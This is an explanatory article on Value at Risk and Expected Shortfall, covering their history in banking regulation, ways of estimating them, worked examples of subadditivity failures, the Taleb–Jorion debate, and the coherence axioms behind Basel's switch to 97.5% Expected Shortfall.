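# Value at Risk, Expected Shortfall and the Measurement of Rare Catastrophic Losses

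## Loss distributions and what a risk measure does

Value at Risk (VaR) and Expected Shortfall (ES) are the two numbers that banks, investors and financial regulators use most often to describe how large a loss could be. VaR is a threshold that losses should cross only rarely, for instance on one day in a hundred. ES is the average loss in that worst hundredth of cases. Large American banks developed VaR in the 1980s to monitor their trading, and in 1996 an international committee of supervisors agreed to let banks use it to calculate how much capital they must hold. Machine-learning researchers have since applied both measures to AI systems that seldom fail but sometimes fail badly. In both fields, people usually calculate VaR and ES from past data, which may not include the losses they fear most because those losses are so rare.

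### The distribution behind the number

A loss distribution lists the possible losses over a stated period, with the probability of each. Losses count as positive numbers, so a gain is a negative loss. In a simple example, a firm that sells disaster insurance pays out nothing in most periods and 100 once in a long while (the unit could be millions of dollars).

| Loss over the period | Probability | Contribution to the average loss |
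|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0.8 |

The average loss is 0.8 per period, so if the firm charges a premium of 1 (not included in the table), it makes money on average. The average wait for a claim is 125 periods. This position is a good test of a risk measure because anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

The stated period is the horizon, which traders call the holding period. Its length depends on who bears the loss and how fast they can get out. One day is usual on a trading desk, and Danielsson (2025), in *Risk Measures*, a set of lectures from the London School of Economics, considers even two weeks rather long for VaR. Pension funds and industrial companies, though, have reason to look further ahead. Danielsson gives the example of three people who would worry about quite different losses if each put $1 million into Amazon shares: a day trader who will sell within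 the week, a fund manager whose bonus depends on the quarter, and a 22-year-old saving for old age.

Real portfolios have far more than two possible outcomes. Suppose a bank simulates 1,000 equally likely results for tomorrow and ranks them from the smallest loss to the largest. The 990th loss is the 99% quantile, and the ten outcomes beyond it, or 1% of the total, are the tail. The 99% is the confidence level, written α, and is the share of outcomes the bank has decided to treat as ordinary. The bank could also choose 95% or 99.9%, since there is no mathematical reason to prefer 99%.

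A risk measure is a rule that turns the whole loss distribution into one number. This is useful because a board can set a limit on a single number but not on a thousand simulated outcomes. However, very different distributions can produce the same number. The insurance seller has an average loss of 0.8, and so does someone who is certain to lose exactly 0.8. Every risk measure discards some information about the distribution, and choosing between measures is largely a matter of deciding which information to discard.

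Danielsson uses "risk measure" for the mathematical concept and "risk measurement" for the number obtained by applying it to data. A sound risk measure can still give a badly wrong measurement, because nobody observes risk directly. At the end of a trading day, analysts know the day's return, but they have to infer the distribution it came from using prices.

### What the standard deviation leaves out

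For decades the standard measure of financial risk was the standard deviation, called volatility in finance. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In 1952 Harry Markowitz built the theory of portfolio choice on its square, the variance. Three months later A. D. Roy published a similar method, though Markowitz's became the textbook version. Roy wanted an upper bound on the probability that a portfolio's return would fall below some "catastrophic" level (Holton, 2002, *History of Value-at-Risk*).

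The first problem with standard deviation is that squaring removes the sign, so gains and losses count alike. The insurance seller's losses have a standard deviation of about 8.9. The reverse position, which gains 100 with probability 0.8% and otherwise gains nothing, has the same standard deviation, although it is something like a free lottery ticket. Danielsson gives the example of three assets that all have a mean of zero and a volatility of one. An investor who looks only at mean and variance has no reason to prefer any of them, but most people would have a preference. A trader investing someone else's money would probably choose the asset that usually makes a small gain and occasionally takes a large loss.

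The standard deviation also gives little information about the far tail. Suppose an analyst knows only that the insurance seller's losses have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 8.9, and wants the probability of losing 100 or more. If the losses followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, 100 would be about eleven standard deviations above the mean and the probability would be roughly 4 in 10²⁹. The true probability is 0.8%. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality shows that, given this mean and standard deviation, the probability could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%. The insurance seller therefore has the highest probability of such a loss that its mean and standard deviation allow, yet an analyst with only those two figures could not distinguish it from a position that never loses 100 or more.

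The standard deviation is still useful when returns follow a normal distribution, because the mean and standard deviation then determine every quantile. Danielsson objects that most financial returns, if not all, do not follow one, and that volatility is then likely to understate risk systematically.

### Heavy tails and the tail index

The usual way in which returns break the assumption is by having a heavy tail, also known as a fat tail, in which the probability of a loss falls slowly as its size grows. The plainest example is a power law. Far enough out, the probability of a loss larger than x is

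P(loss > x) = C · x^(−a)

where C is a constant and a is the tail index. Doubling the size of the loss divides its probability by 2 to the power a, however large the loss already is. The lower the index, the heavier the tail.

A bell curve centred on zero and a power law with a tail index of 2 can both be scaled to give a 1% probability of a loss above 10.

| Loss larger than | Bell curve | Power law, tail index 2 |
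|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | about 1 in 610,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 30 | about 1 in 670 billion | 1 in 900 |
| 100 | less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 10,000 |

Both portfolios have a 99% quantile of 10. A risk manager who saw only that number would not know that a loss ten times as large is practically impossible in one portfolio and possible, though rare, in the other.

When the tail index is 2 or below, the standard deviation of losses is infinite, and when it is 1 or below, the average loss is infinite too. Any actual sample still has a finite average and standard deviation, so calculating them won't reveal that the true values are infinite. Even when the true average is finite, a few events can dominate it. If losses follow a power law over their whole range, the worst 1% of them make up a tenth of the long-run total when the index is 2, and about two thirds when it is 1.1.

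The insurance seller has no heavy tail in this sense, because it can never lose more than 100. Its danger comes only from the rarity of the loss. A heavy tail adds a second difficulty, because the worst loss so far does not limit how large the next one can be.

### From a daily report to a banking rule

VaR came out of the need for a common measure of risk. During the 1970s and 1980s banks and securities firms began trading derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and each trading desk measured its exposure in its own terms. As Holton remarks, nobody can add the sensitivity of a crude oil position to that of a yen position. RiskMetrics Group's *Risk Management* (1999), a guide for practitioners, points out that face value didn't help either, because two derivatives with the same face value could carry very different risks. VaR expressed risk as a probable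 loss in dollars, which meant the same thing on every desk.

In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission reset the safety margins that securities firms had to hold against their investments. The new margins were meant to cover, with 95% confidence, possible losses during the 30 days it would take to liquidate a troubled firm. Holton counts the rule as a rudimentary VaR, although it did not use the name.

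J.P. Morgan built its own firm-wide system in the late 1980s. The bank tracked several hundred market prices and rates and, once a quarter, re-estimated from past data how they moved together. Each day the trading units reported by e-mail how much their positions would gain or lose if each price or rate moved slightly. The system used these reports to calculate a standard deviation for the whole bank. It then assumed a normal distribution to calculate the loss that the bank would be expected to exceed on one day in twenty. From 1990 this figure went into a report for the 4:15 p.m. treasury meeting in New York, and from there to the chairman, Dennis Weatherstone.

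Replacing the standard deviation with VaR made a bank's risk figure easier to understand. But a bank that calculated VaR from a normal distribution learned little more about rare losses, because VaR is then just the standard deviation rescaled and shifted by the mean.

J.P. Morgan demonstrated the system at a research conference in 1993, and some of the clients there asked to buy or lease it. The bank was not a software company, so Till Guldimann, who ran its research for clients, proposed giving the method away. The bank released it as RiskMetrics in October 1994. According to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics*, the release consisted of a fifty-page technical document and a free set of volatilities and correlations for roughly twenty markets. Holton credits RiskMetrics with making VaR known, but does not consider it a technical breakthrough because other firms already used similar or better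 methods. The timing helped, since California's Orange County announced losses that same year that would reach $1.7 billion, and the British bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 after one trader in Singapore lost $1.4 billion.

Danielsson says more bluntly that J.P. Morgan's motive was to reduce the capital it had to hold. This is compatible with Holton's account, which explains why the bank published in the form it did. Danielsson's explains why a bank would care which measure its regulators adopted.

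The regulators were the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (then spelled Basle), which brings together central banks and supervisors from the leading industrial countries. Its 1988 accord set minimum capital for banks with bad loans in mind and made no specific provision for trading losses. In April 1993 the committee proposed a fixed formula for setting capital against those losses. Many banks already had their own, more refined models, and commentators called the formula a step backwards. Under the amendment of January 1996, summarised that December by the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision (1996), a bank could use the standardised method or, under supervisory guidance, the results of its internal models. The rules would take effect by the end of 1997 at the latest.

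The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets out the conditions for using a model. A bank had to compute VaR every day at a 99% confidence level, for a price move equivalent to ten trading days, using at least one year of past data, and hold capital equal to a multiple of the result. One reason the committee gave for the multiple was that market prices have "fat tails", which models built on the normal distribution miss, so supervisors already knew about VaR's main weakness when they made it official.

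### What capital is for

Capital, in this setting, is chiefly the owners' money: what shareholders have paid in and the profits they have left in the business. It takes losses first. A bank with assets worth 100 might owe 92 to depositors and other lenders, which leaves 8 of capital. If the assets lose 5, the owners are down to 3 and the bank can still repay everyone in full. If the assets lose 10, the owners have nothing left and the lenders are short by 2. (The rules also let a bank count certain kinds of long-term and short-term debt towards its capital requirement. The 1996 amendment barred a bank from repaying the short-term kind, or paying interest on it, if the payment would take its capital below the minimum.)

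Depositors lend money to banks, but most do not insist that a bank hold enough capital, because governments insure their deposits. Holton explains bank capital rules as a consequence of this insurance, which removed the danger of runs and depositors' reason to check whether a bank was sound, leaving regulators to check instead. VaR gave regulators a way to tie the amount of capital to the risks each bank was taking.

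The insurance seller's capital needs are easy to calculate because the table gives the size and probability of the disaster. Capital of 100 covers any claim, while capital of 10 leaves customers 90 short if the disaster happens. A supervisor would have only the firm's past results. If periods are independent, the chance of a hundred in a row without a loss is 0.992 to the power 100, or about 45%. In that case, the supervisor could not tell from the record whether the firm could lose 100 or nothing at all.

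## Value at Risk: a threshold for losses

VaR is a quantile of the loss distribution. If L is the loss over the chosen horizon and α is the confidence level, Frikha (2024), in *Value-at-Risk, Expected Shortfall and coherent risk measures*, defines it as

VaR_α(L) = the smallest ℓ for which P(L > ℓ) ≤ 1 − α

An analyst can find the 99% VaR by starting from a low loss level and raising it until the probability of losing more falls to 1% or less. When losses vary smoothly, that probability is exactly 1% at the VaR. For positions like the insurance seller's, the probability falls in jumps and may never equal 1%, which is why the definition uses "smallest" and "≤".

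### How to read a VaR figure

Danielsson gives the example of a £1 billion commodities trading book with a one-day 99% VaR of £10 million. The bank should expect to lose £10 million or more on about one day in a hundred, or roughly once every five months of trading. The time between such losses varies. If one day's result has no influence on the next, the bank has a 37% chance of getting through a hundred days without one and a 26% chance of suffering two or more.

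So £10 million is roughly the least the bank will lose on its bad days, which is why Danielsson describes VaR as the "best of worst case scenarios". Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, called VaR the "expected worst loss over a given horizon at a given confidence level". This is accurate, but readers who overlook "at a given confidence level" can easily mistake VaR for the maximum loss.

A VaR figure cannot be interpreted without its horizon and confidence level. According to Danielsson, confidence levels of 95% to 99% are very common, trading floors often use 90%, and firms assessing whether they would survive a crisis may use 99.9%. Horizons are longer for loans than for trading desks, and Frikha gives one year as typical for loans. Some authors state the tail probability instead of the confidence level, so a "1% VaR" and a "99% VaR" are the same thing. VaR is negative when a position shows a gain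 even at the chosen quantile. In that case, Danielsson recommends a more extreme level or another measure.

### Three ways to compute it

The definition does not specify how to estimate the loss distribution. The textbook *Value-at-Risk* traces the usual methods to the 1995 edition of the RiskMetrics technical document, in which Till Guldimann identified three practical ones: historical simulation, a parametric formula and Monte Carlo simulation. All three start from the bank's current positions, since the bank wants to know what those could lose.

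Historical simulation applies past market movements to today's portfolio. The bank collects the daily changes in every relevant price and interest rate over, say, the last 500 trading days. It applies the first day's changes to current prices, revalues the portfolio and records the gain or loss. Repeating this for the other 499 days gives 500 hypothetical results. The 99% VaR is the sixth largest loss, because five of the 500 results, or 1%, are worse. The French trade magazine Banque (1997) mentions the more conservative option of using the largest loss.

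The method does not assume that returns follow a bell curve, and the bank does not have to estimate correlations, because it uses price changes that occurred together on each past day. These advantages may explain the method's popularity. In a 2011 survey of 18 financial institutions by McKinsey & Company and Solum Financial Partners, 75% used it as their main simulation approach.

Its main weakness is that the estimate depends on a few observations from one period. With one year of data, the minimum under the 1996 Basle rules, the 99% VaR is the third largest of about 250 losses. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2012), in *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity*, call this the tail coarseness problem. With so few observations, an asset with a relatively heavy tail can easily have a lower estimated VaR than one with a thinner tail. If a government kept its currency pegged throughout the period,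 the data will contain no devaluation, however likely one has become.

The parametric method uses a formula in place of the list of past days. If losses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

VaR_α = μ + σ · z_α

where z_α is the corresponding quantile of the standard bell curve, 1.645 at 95% and 2.326 at 99%. J.P. Morgan's system of the late 1980s worked this way. The bank has to supply the size of each position, its sensitivity to each market price, and the volatilities and correlations of those prices.

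Suppose a bank has two trading positions, both with an average loss of zero. Their standard deviations are $3 million and $4 million, and their correlation is 0.5. The variance of the total is 3² + 4² + 2 × 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 37, so the standard deviation is about $6.1 million and the 99% VaR is about $14.1 million. The calculation requires little computation, which mattered a good deal when computers were slow.

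The main weakness is the bell curve, which misses heavy tails. The bank adds a further error when it treats losses as proportional to market moves. Frikha takes a holding of five shares priced at 100 each, with a daily volatility of 10%. Over one day the 99% VaR is about 100. Over a hundred days the correct figure is about 450, but the proportional shortcut gives about 1,150, more than twice what the shares are worth. The shortcut overstates the risk here, but it can understate the risk for a trader who has sold options, because losses on those options grow faster than the price move.

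VaR is also harder to estimate over longer horizons. Danielsson estimates that a ten-day VaR needs at least 3,000 trading days of data, or about twelve years, and that data from twelve years ago are in most cases fairly useless. A common workaround is to multiply the one-day VaR by the square root of ten, about 3.2. This gives the correct ten-day VaR only if daily returns are independent and follow the same normal distribution.

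In Monte Carlo simulation, the bank generates its own scenarios. It chooses a statistical model of how prices move together, estimates the model's parameters and has a computer draw perhaps 10,000 random scenarios. For a single price, the computer can pick a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and take the matching quantile of the model's distribution, say the 37% quantile for 0.37. Many such draws reproduce the distribution. The bank then revalues the portfolio in every scenario and takes the 99% quantile of the resulting losses as its VaR.

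This method can handle options and heavy tails, but only if the modeller includes them. Its main weakness is this dependence on the model. More draws reduce the simulation's random error but do not correct errors in the model. If a modeller puts the probability of the insurance seller's disaster at 0.1% when it is really 0.8%, a million simulated periods will contain about 1,000 disasters instead of about 8,000.

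### Losses beyond the threshold

Now suppose the bank has the distribution exactly right. The insurance seller's chance of losing anything is 0.8%, which is below 1%, so the 99% VaR is 0.

If the possible loss rises from 100 to 1,000,000, the average loss per period rises from 0.8 to 8,000. The 99% VaR is still 0, because the probability of losing more than nothing is still 0.8%. The calculation does not include the size of losses beyond the threshold. Danielsson asks whether a VaR of $1,000 means potential losses of $1,001 or $10 million. Hull, in *VAR versus expected shortfall*, imagines a trader who must keep VaR below $10 million and does so with a portfolio that has a 1% chance of losing $500 million.

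Raising the confidence level makes VaR reflect some rare disasters, but not all of them. At 99.5%, the insurance seller's VaR rises from 0 to 100, because the disaster's 0.8% probability is greater than the 0.5% left in the tail. If the disaster had a probability of 0.4%, the 99.5% VaR would be 0 again. Whatever level a supervisor picks, a position can have a disaster just too unlikely to affect its VaR, and a higher level leaves fewer past losses from which to estimate VaR.

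### Why two safe positions can look risky together

Suppose the firm sells a second contract, identical to the first and independent of it. The chance that neither pays out is 0.992 × 0.992, or 98.41%.

| Combined loss | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.41% |
| 100 | 1.587% |
| 200 | 0.0064% |

The firm now has a 1.59% chance of losing something. That is above 1%, so the 99% VaR of the two contracts together is 100, the next possible loss above 0, even though each contract has a VaR of 0 on its own. This violates subadditivity, the requirement that the risk of two positions together never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Subadditivity is one of the four axioms of a coherent risk measure.

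Two contracts provide more insurance than one, so a better comparison keeps the amount of insurance the same. A firm that takes half of each contract has the same average loss as a firm that takes the whole of one, and its chance of losing 100 falls from 0.8% to 0.0064%. Most people would call that a large improvement, but the 99% VaR rises from 0 to 50 because the chance of losing at least 50 rises from 0.8% to about 1.6%, which is above the 1% threshold.

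Frikha finds the same reversal in a bond portfolio. An investor has €10,000 to put into bonds that cost €100 each and repay €105 after a year, or nothing if the issuer defaults. Each issuer has a 2% chance of default, independently of the others. If the investor buys a hundred bonds from one issuer, the 95% VaR is −€500, meaning a gain of €500, despite a 2% chance of losing everything. Buying one bond from each of a hundred issuers raises the 95% VaR to a loss of €25. An investor who went by VaR would therefore choose the single issuer, even though the investor with a hundred issuers would lose everything only if all of them defaulted.

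This can also happen when the lender recovers part of a defaulted loan. Hull considers two loans of $10 million, each with a 1.25% chance of default. If a loan defaults, the lender is equally likely to recover any share of the principal. A loan that does not default earns $200,000, and the two never default together. The 99% VaR is $2 million for each loan and $5.8 million for the pair, which is $1.8 million more than the sum of the individual VaRs.

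Firms can reduce the capital they need under a VaR rule by splitting up. An insurer holding both contracts would need capital of 100 to cover its 99% VaR. If it moved each contract into a separate subsidiary, neither subsidiary would need any capital under the same rule. The customers would be owed the same amount, but no capital would be set aside to pay them. Similar incentives can operate within a company. If head office charges each desk for the VaR it contributes, two desks may prefer to stay separate. *Value at Risk Expected Shortfall and Marginal Risk Contribution* warns of such "centrifugal forces", which top managers presumably do not want.

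Because VaR isn't subadditive, a bank's head office also can't treat the sum of its desks' VaRs as an upper limit on the VaR of the whole bank. Hull reports that when risk managers combine the London and New York portfolios, they sometimes find that the total VaR is higher than the sum of the two.

### When VaR is subadditive

For the two insurance contracts, these failures occur only at confidence levels between about 98.4% and 99.2%. At 99.5%, each contract has a VaR of 100 and so does the pair, which is well below the sum of 200. A supervisor could avoid the failures by choosing a level outside the range, but that requires knowing the probabilities, and a supervisor who knew them would have little need for VaR.

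For some families of distributions, the problem never arises at the confidence levels people use. The best known are the elliptical distributions, named for the ellipses that join equally likely combinations of losses. They include the normal distribution and the heavier-tailed multivariate Student-t. In such a family, every portfolio's loss distribution has the same shape and differs only in its centre and spread. VaR is then the centre plus a fixed multiple of the spread, and spreads combine as standard deviations do. The two trading positions in the parametric example have separate VaRs of about $7.0 million and $9.3 million, which add up to $16.3 million, more than their joint VaR of $14.1 million.

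Heavy tails alone do not cause the failure either. Daníelsson and colleagues proved that, when two assets have power-law tails with the same index above 1, VaR is subadditive sufficiently far into the tail, even if the assets depend on each other. The theorem excludes some degenerate cases, for which they proved a slightly weaker result. Two independent losses illustrate why. A very large total almost always comes from one very large loss, so the total is about twice as likely to exceed a high threshold as the loss on one position. With a tail index of a, the joint VaR is therefore about 2^(1/a) times the VaR of one position, compared with 2 times for the sum of the two VaRs. An index of 2 gives a factor of 1.41. At an index of 1, the joint VaR equals the sum, and at 0.5 it is four times the VaR of one position, so diversification increases the measured risk. Daníelsson compares this extreme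 case to a buffet where one of the dishes may be poisoned, so it is safer to eat only one dish.

Most financial assets appear to have an index above 1, and Danielsson concludes that VaR is subadditive in almost all practical cases. But the theorem holds only far enough into the tail, and it does not specify how far. A bank using historical simulation can still find violations caused only by having so few extreme observations. Danielsson's exceptions include junk bonds, electricity prices, currencies whose pegs occasionally break, and options sold against extreme market moves. Several of these resemble the insurance seller, with steady small gains and a rare large loss. Such exceptions may be a small share of all assets, but a bank most needs a reliable measure for them.

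The European Union's Solvency II directive applies VaR to insurers over a long horizon. An insurer's capital requirement is the 99.5% VaR of its own funds (broadly, the surplus of its assets over its liabilities) over one year. A loss beyond that level should occur about once in 200 years. Insurance is a borderline case for whether pooling risks reduces VaR. Daníelsson and colleagues note that the tail index of insurance portfolios outside life insurance is around 1, and they give this as one reason why most insurance treaties cap the payout. Without caps, pooling such risks might reduce VaR very little, or even raise it. Low correlation does not guarantee a reduction. *Correlation, Tail Dependence and Diversification* sets out to show that correlation is "completely disjoint" from diversification under Solvency II's measure. The two insurance contracts have zero correlation, yet pooling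 them does not reduce VaR at 99%.

### Taleb and Jorion

The best-known dispute about VaR began with a magazine interview, Derivatives Strategy's *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996). Taleb, an options trader with statistical training, called VaR "charlatanism" because it was an attempt to estimate the risks of rare events, which he thought nobody could do scientifically. He said a bank would need good forecasts of volatilities and correlations to calculate VaR, and that his own forecasts had been bad for almost fifteen years.

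Taleb also rejected the idea that a flawed number is better than none. He argued that a bank that trusts its VaR will take larger positions than it otherwise would, just as a pilot with a defective altimeter will crash when a pilot with no altimeter would look out of the window. Asked for an alternative, Taleb recommended less borrowing, "less naive diversification" and less reliance on strategies that require constant trading.

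Philippe Jorion, a finance professor at the University of California, Irvine, defended VaR in the same magazine in 1997. He argued that VaR was meant to describe the range within which gains and losses would usually fall, never the worst possible outcome. He saw its greatest benefit as the discipline it imposed. To calculate VaR, a bank has to find out what it owns, confront its exposures and set up a proper risk management function, and Jorion thought this process might matter as much as the result.

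Taleb (1997), in *Against Value-at-Risk*, replied that he and Jorion agreed on many core points and differed mainly over what to do. Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted to suspend it. Taleb proposed that risk managers instead list crisis scenarios with the loss in each, such as $150,000 if two securities reached certain prices, and attach no probabilities until they had better ways of estimating them. He argued that the aim of risk management was survival, so working on average was no defence of VaR, and cited the Chicago legend of a trader who made 8 million in eight years and lost 80 million in eight minutes.

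They also disagreed about Orange County, which defenders of VaR presented as a disaster it could have prevented. Taleb answered that the county had simply borrowed too much. A 10% fall ruins an investor with leverage of ten to one, and no probabilities are needed to work that out. This is a good reply to the claim about Orange County, and it also exposes a gap in Jorion's broader argument about discipline. A bank has to gather the same information about its positions to calculate its leverage or draw up a list of scenarios as it does to calculate VaR. The argument therefore supports having some firm-wide report, but gives no special reason for that report to contain a quantile.

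Jorion was less complacent about VaR than Taleb's rhetoric suggests. *Risk2*, published before the exchange, was about the estimation error in VaR, although Jorion still considered the measure indispensable. Taleb allowed that VaR might capture the risks of common events, "those that do not matter". Their remaining disagreement was largely about whether a figure for ordinary days makes managers more or less careful about extraordinary ones. Jorion expected it to make them more careful and Taleb expected the opposite, but neither offered much evidence beyond experience and anecdote.

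In 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly went bankrupt. Jorion's *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* describes the backlash that followed, as critics pointed out that some institutions had lost more than their VaR, sometimes by large amounts. A loss larger than a 99% VaR does not by itself discredit the estimate, since such a loss should occur on about one day in a hundred. If such losses occur much more often than that, the estimate was wrong. Their size is harder to use as evidence for or against the estimate, because VaR does not specify how large they will be.

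A few years later, Jorion (2001) reviewed a book by Taleb in *Take a chance on this* and agreed that recent historical data are inadequate for measuring infrequent risks. But Jorion saw no difference between Taleb's alternative and the stress tests that risk managers already used, and noted that both depend on people's ability to imagine the worst case. Taleb's method works very well for the insurance seller, because a list with the single entry "disaster, loss of 100" is far more informative than a VaR of 0. However, the firm's managers would have to think of the disaster before they could list it.

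## Expected Shortfall: the average loss beyond the threshold

The insurance seller's 99% VaR is 0 whether the disaster costs 100 or 1,000,000. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, traced the problem to the question behind the number. A bank that calculates VaR is asking for the minimum loss in its worst 1% of cases. They thought it more natural to ask for the average loss in those cases, and the answer to that question is Expected Shortfall:

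ES_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from α to 1

ES is the average of VaR over all confidence levels above α. The insurance seller's VaR is 0 at levels from 99% to 99.2% and 100 at every level above that. The loss is therefore 0 in a fifth of the worst 1% of cases and 100 in the other four fifths, so the 99% ES is 80. If the disaster costs 1,000 instead, the ES is 800.

Estimating ES from data is hardly more work than estimating VaR. A bank with 500 days of past losses ranks them as before, takes the sixth largest as its 99% VaR, and averages the five larger ones to get its 99% ES. At the same confidence level, ES is at least as large as VaR.

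### Losses that come in jumps

A simpler measure, the tail conditional expectation, is the average of all losses at or above VaR. When losses vary smoothly, exactly 1% of outcomes lie at or above the 99% VaR, and this average equals ES. When losses come in jumps, the share can be much larger than 1%. The insurance seller's VaR is 0 and every outcome is at least 0, so the tail conditional expectation is the average of all outcomes, which is 0.8. For two independent contracts, the VaR is 100 and the average of the losses at or above it is about 100.4. This is far more than the total of 1.6 for the two contracts measured separately, so the tail conditional expectation violates subadditivity, as VaR does.

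Counting only losses strictly above VaR does not solve the problem, because the result for one contract would be 100 even if the disaster had a probability of one in a million.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, dealt with jumps by counting only as many of the outcomes at the VaR as are needed to fill the tail exactly:

ES_α(L) = [ E(L; L > VaR) + VaR × (1 − α − P(L > VaR)) ] / (1 − α)

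Here E(L; L > VaR) is the sum of all losses above VaR, each multiplied by its probability. For the two contracts together, the loss of 200 accounts for 0.0064 percentage points of the worst 1%, and losses of 100 account for the remaining 0.9936. The ES is therefore 100.64, compared with a total of 160 when the contracts are measured separately. If a firm takes half of each contract instead of the whole of one, its ES falls from 80 to 50.32, while its VaR rises from 0 to 50.

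Jumps are common in practice. Acerbi and Tasche mention portfolios of untraded loans, where each borrower either repays or defaults, and portfolios containing derivatives. For such portfolios, a small change in the confidence level can change VaR drastically. The insurance seller's VaR jumps from 0 to 100 as the level passes 99.2%, while its ES rises gradually, from 80 at 99% to about 89 at 99.1% and 100 at 99.2%.

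ES can also be easier to estimate. If the disaster had a probability of exactly 1%, the 99% VaR estimated from past losses would keep switching between 0 and 100 however long the record grew, while the average of the worst 1% of the record would settle at 100.

Acerbi and Tasche also proved that this measure is identical to Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), which other researchers had defined differently.

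### The four axioms of coherence

In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath published four properties that a sensible risk measure should have. They called a measure coherent if it had all four. In the table, ρ is the risk measure.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L₁ ≤ L₂ in every outcome, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂) | A position that never loses more than another is no riskier |
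| Translation invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | A certain extra loss of c adds c to the risk, and c in cash removes it |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(hL) = h · ρ(L) for h > 0 | Doubling a position doubles its risk |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) | Two positions together are no riskier than the sum of the two |

VaR satisfies the first three. ES does too, because it is an average of VaRs and averaging preserves all three properties.

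Acerbi and Tasche prove in a few lines that ES is subadditive. Suppose a bank simulates 1,000 days for two trading desks and picks out the ten worst days for the bank as a whole. Neither desk's average loss on those days can exceed its average loss on its own ten worst days. The bank's ES therefore cannot exceed the sum of the desks' ES. The argument does not work for VaR, which depends on a single position in the ranking.

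A head office can therefore treat the sum of its desks' ES figures as an upper limit for the whole bank. Splitting up an insurer also no longer reduces the capital it needs. If capital equals 99% ES, an insurer with both contracts needs 100.64, while two subsidiaries with one contract each need 160 in total.

Acerbi and Tasche refused to call anything that broke the axioms a risk measure, and compared users of VaR to people who decide how to dress for the weather by reading a barometer. Their position seems too strong, because Daníelsson and colleagues proved that VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail for most financial assets. Coherence alone also doesn't make a measure useful. The average loss satisfies all four axioms, and for the insurance seller it is 0.8.

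Positive homogeneity is the most questionable of the four. A position ten times as large can be more than ten times as risky if selling it would push the price down. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, work with the wider class of convex risk measures, which need not have this property. Convexity requires only that the risk of a blend of two positions be no greater than the same blend of their separate risks.

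### Finding VaR and ES in one step

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to calculate both measures by solving one minimisation problem:

ES_α(L) = the minimum over w of [ w + E(max(L − w, 0)) / (1 − α) ]

In the formula, w can be read as a reserve. Setting aside w costs w, and the firm also pays a penalty for losses beyond the reserve. The penalty is 100 times the average excess at the 99% level and 200 times at 99.5%. The total cost for the insurance seller is as follows.

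| Reserve w | Cost at 99% | Cost at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 160 |
| 50 | 90 | 130 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At 99%, the reserve with the lowest total cost is 0, which is the VaR, and that cost is 80, which is the ES. At 99.5%, all four figures are 100. The best reserve matches the VaR because adding 1 to the reserve w costs 1 and, at the 99% level, reduces the penalty by 100 times the probability of a loss larger than w. Adding to the reserve therefore lowers the total cost as long as that probability is above 1%, and it stops doing so at the VaR.

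The formula is most useful for choosing a portfolio. An investor can search over the reserve and the portfolio together, without first calculating the VaR of every candidate. The problem is also convex, so any local minimum is the best answer, which is not generally true when minimising VaR. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the method to loss distributions with jumps, including any model made of a finite list of scenarios. With such a list, linear programming can handle very large portfolios. Machine-learning researchers use the same formula to train models against their worst outcomes.

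### ES as a worst case over probabilities

ES can also be described without mentioning quantiles. Suppose an adversary may change the probabilities in a model, as long as they still add up to 1 and no outcome becomes more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely as before. At 99% the limit is a factor of 100. ES is the highest average loss the adversary can produce:

ES_α(L) = the maximum of E_Q(L) over all Q with Q ≤ P/(1 − α)

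P stands for the original probabilities and Q for the altered ones. For the insurance seller, the adversary raises the probability of disaster from 0.8% to 80%, and the average loss becomes 80. With two contracts, the adversary raises the probability of losing 200 to 0.64% and assigns the remaining 99.36% to a loss of 100, so the average loss is again 100.64.

Herdegen and Munari (2023) proved this for any loss with a finite average in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, using only basic properties of quantiles. Subadditivity follows almost immediately, because an adversary who must choose one set of probabilities for two positions together can do no more damage than two adversaries who each choose separately.

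ES therefore gives some protection against errors in the model. If the true probabilities are within the permitted factor of the modelled ones, the true average loss is no higher than the ES. But the adversary can only multiply probabilities, so an outcome with a modelled probability of zero stays at zero, and a firm that calculates ES from a record without a disaster gets an ES of 0. Similarly, if a modeller puts the probability of the insurance seller's disaster at 0.001%, the adversary can raise it only to 0.1%, which gives an ES of 0.1, below the true average loss of 0.8.

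### Why Basel uses 97.5%

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which had adopted VaR in 1996, decided to replace it with Expected Shortfall in the models banks use to set capital against trading losses. The committee first proposed the change in May 2012. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) cited VaR's inability to capture "tail risk" as one reason and acknowledged that the VaR-based rules had given banks an incentive to take on such risk.

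The committee lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5% at the same time. For a normal distribution the two changes almost cancel out, as the following table shows. The second row is for a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a tail index of 3.

| Distribution | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 2.34 | 0.5% |
| Student-t, three degrees of freedom | 4.54 | 5.04 | 11% |

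The figures for the normal distribution are in standard deviations. The Student-t figures are in that distribution's own standard units, and one standard deviation equals 1.73 of them.

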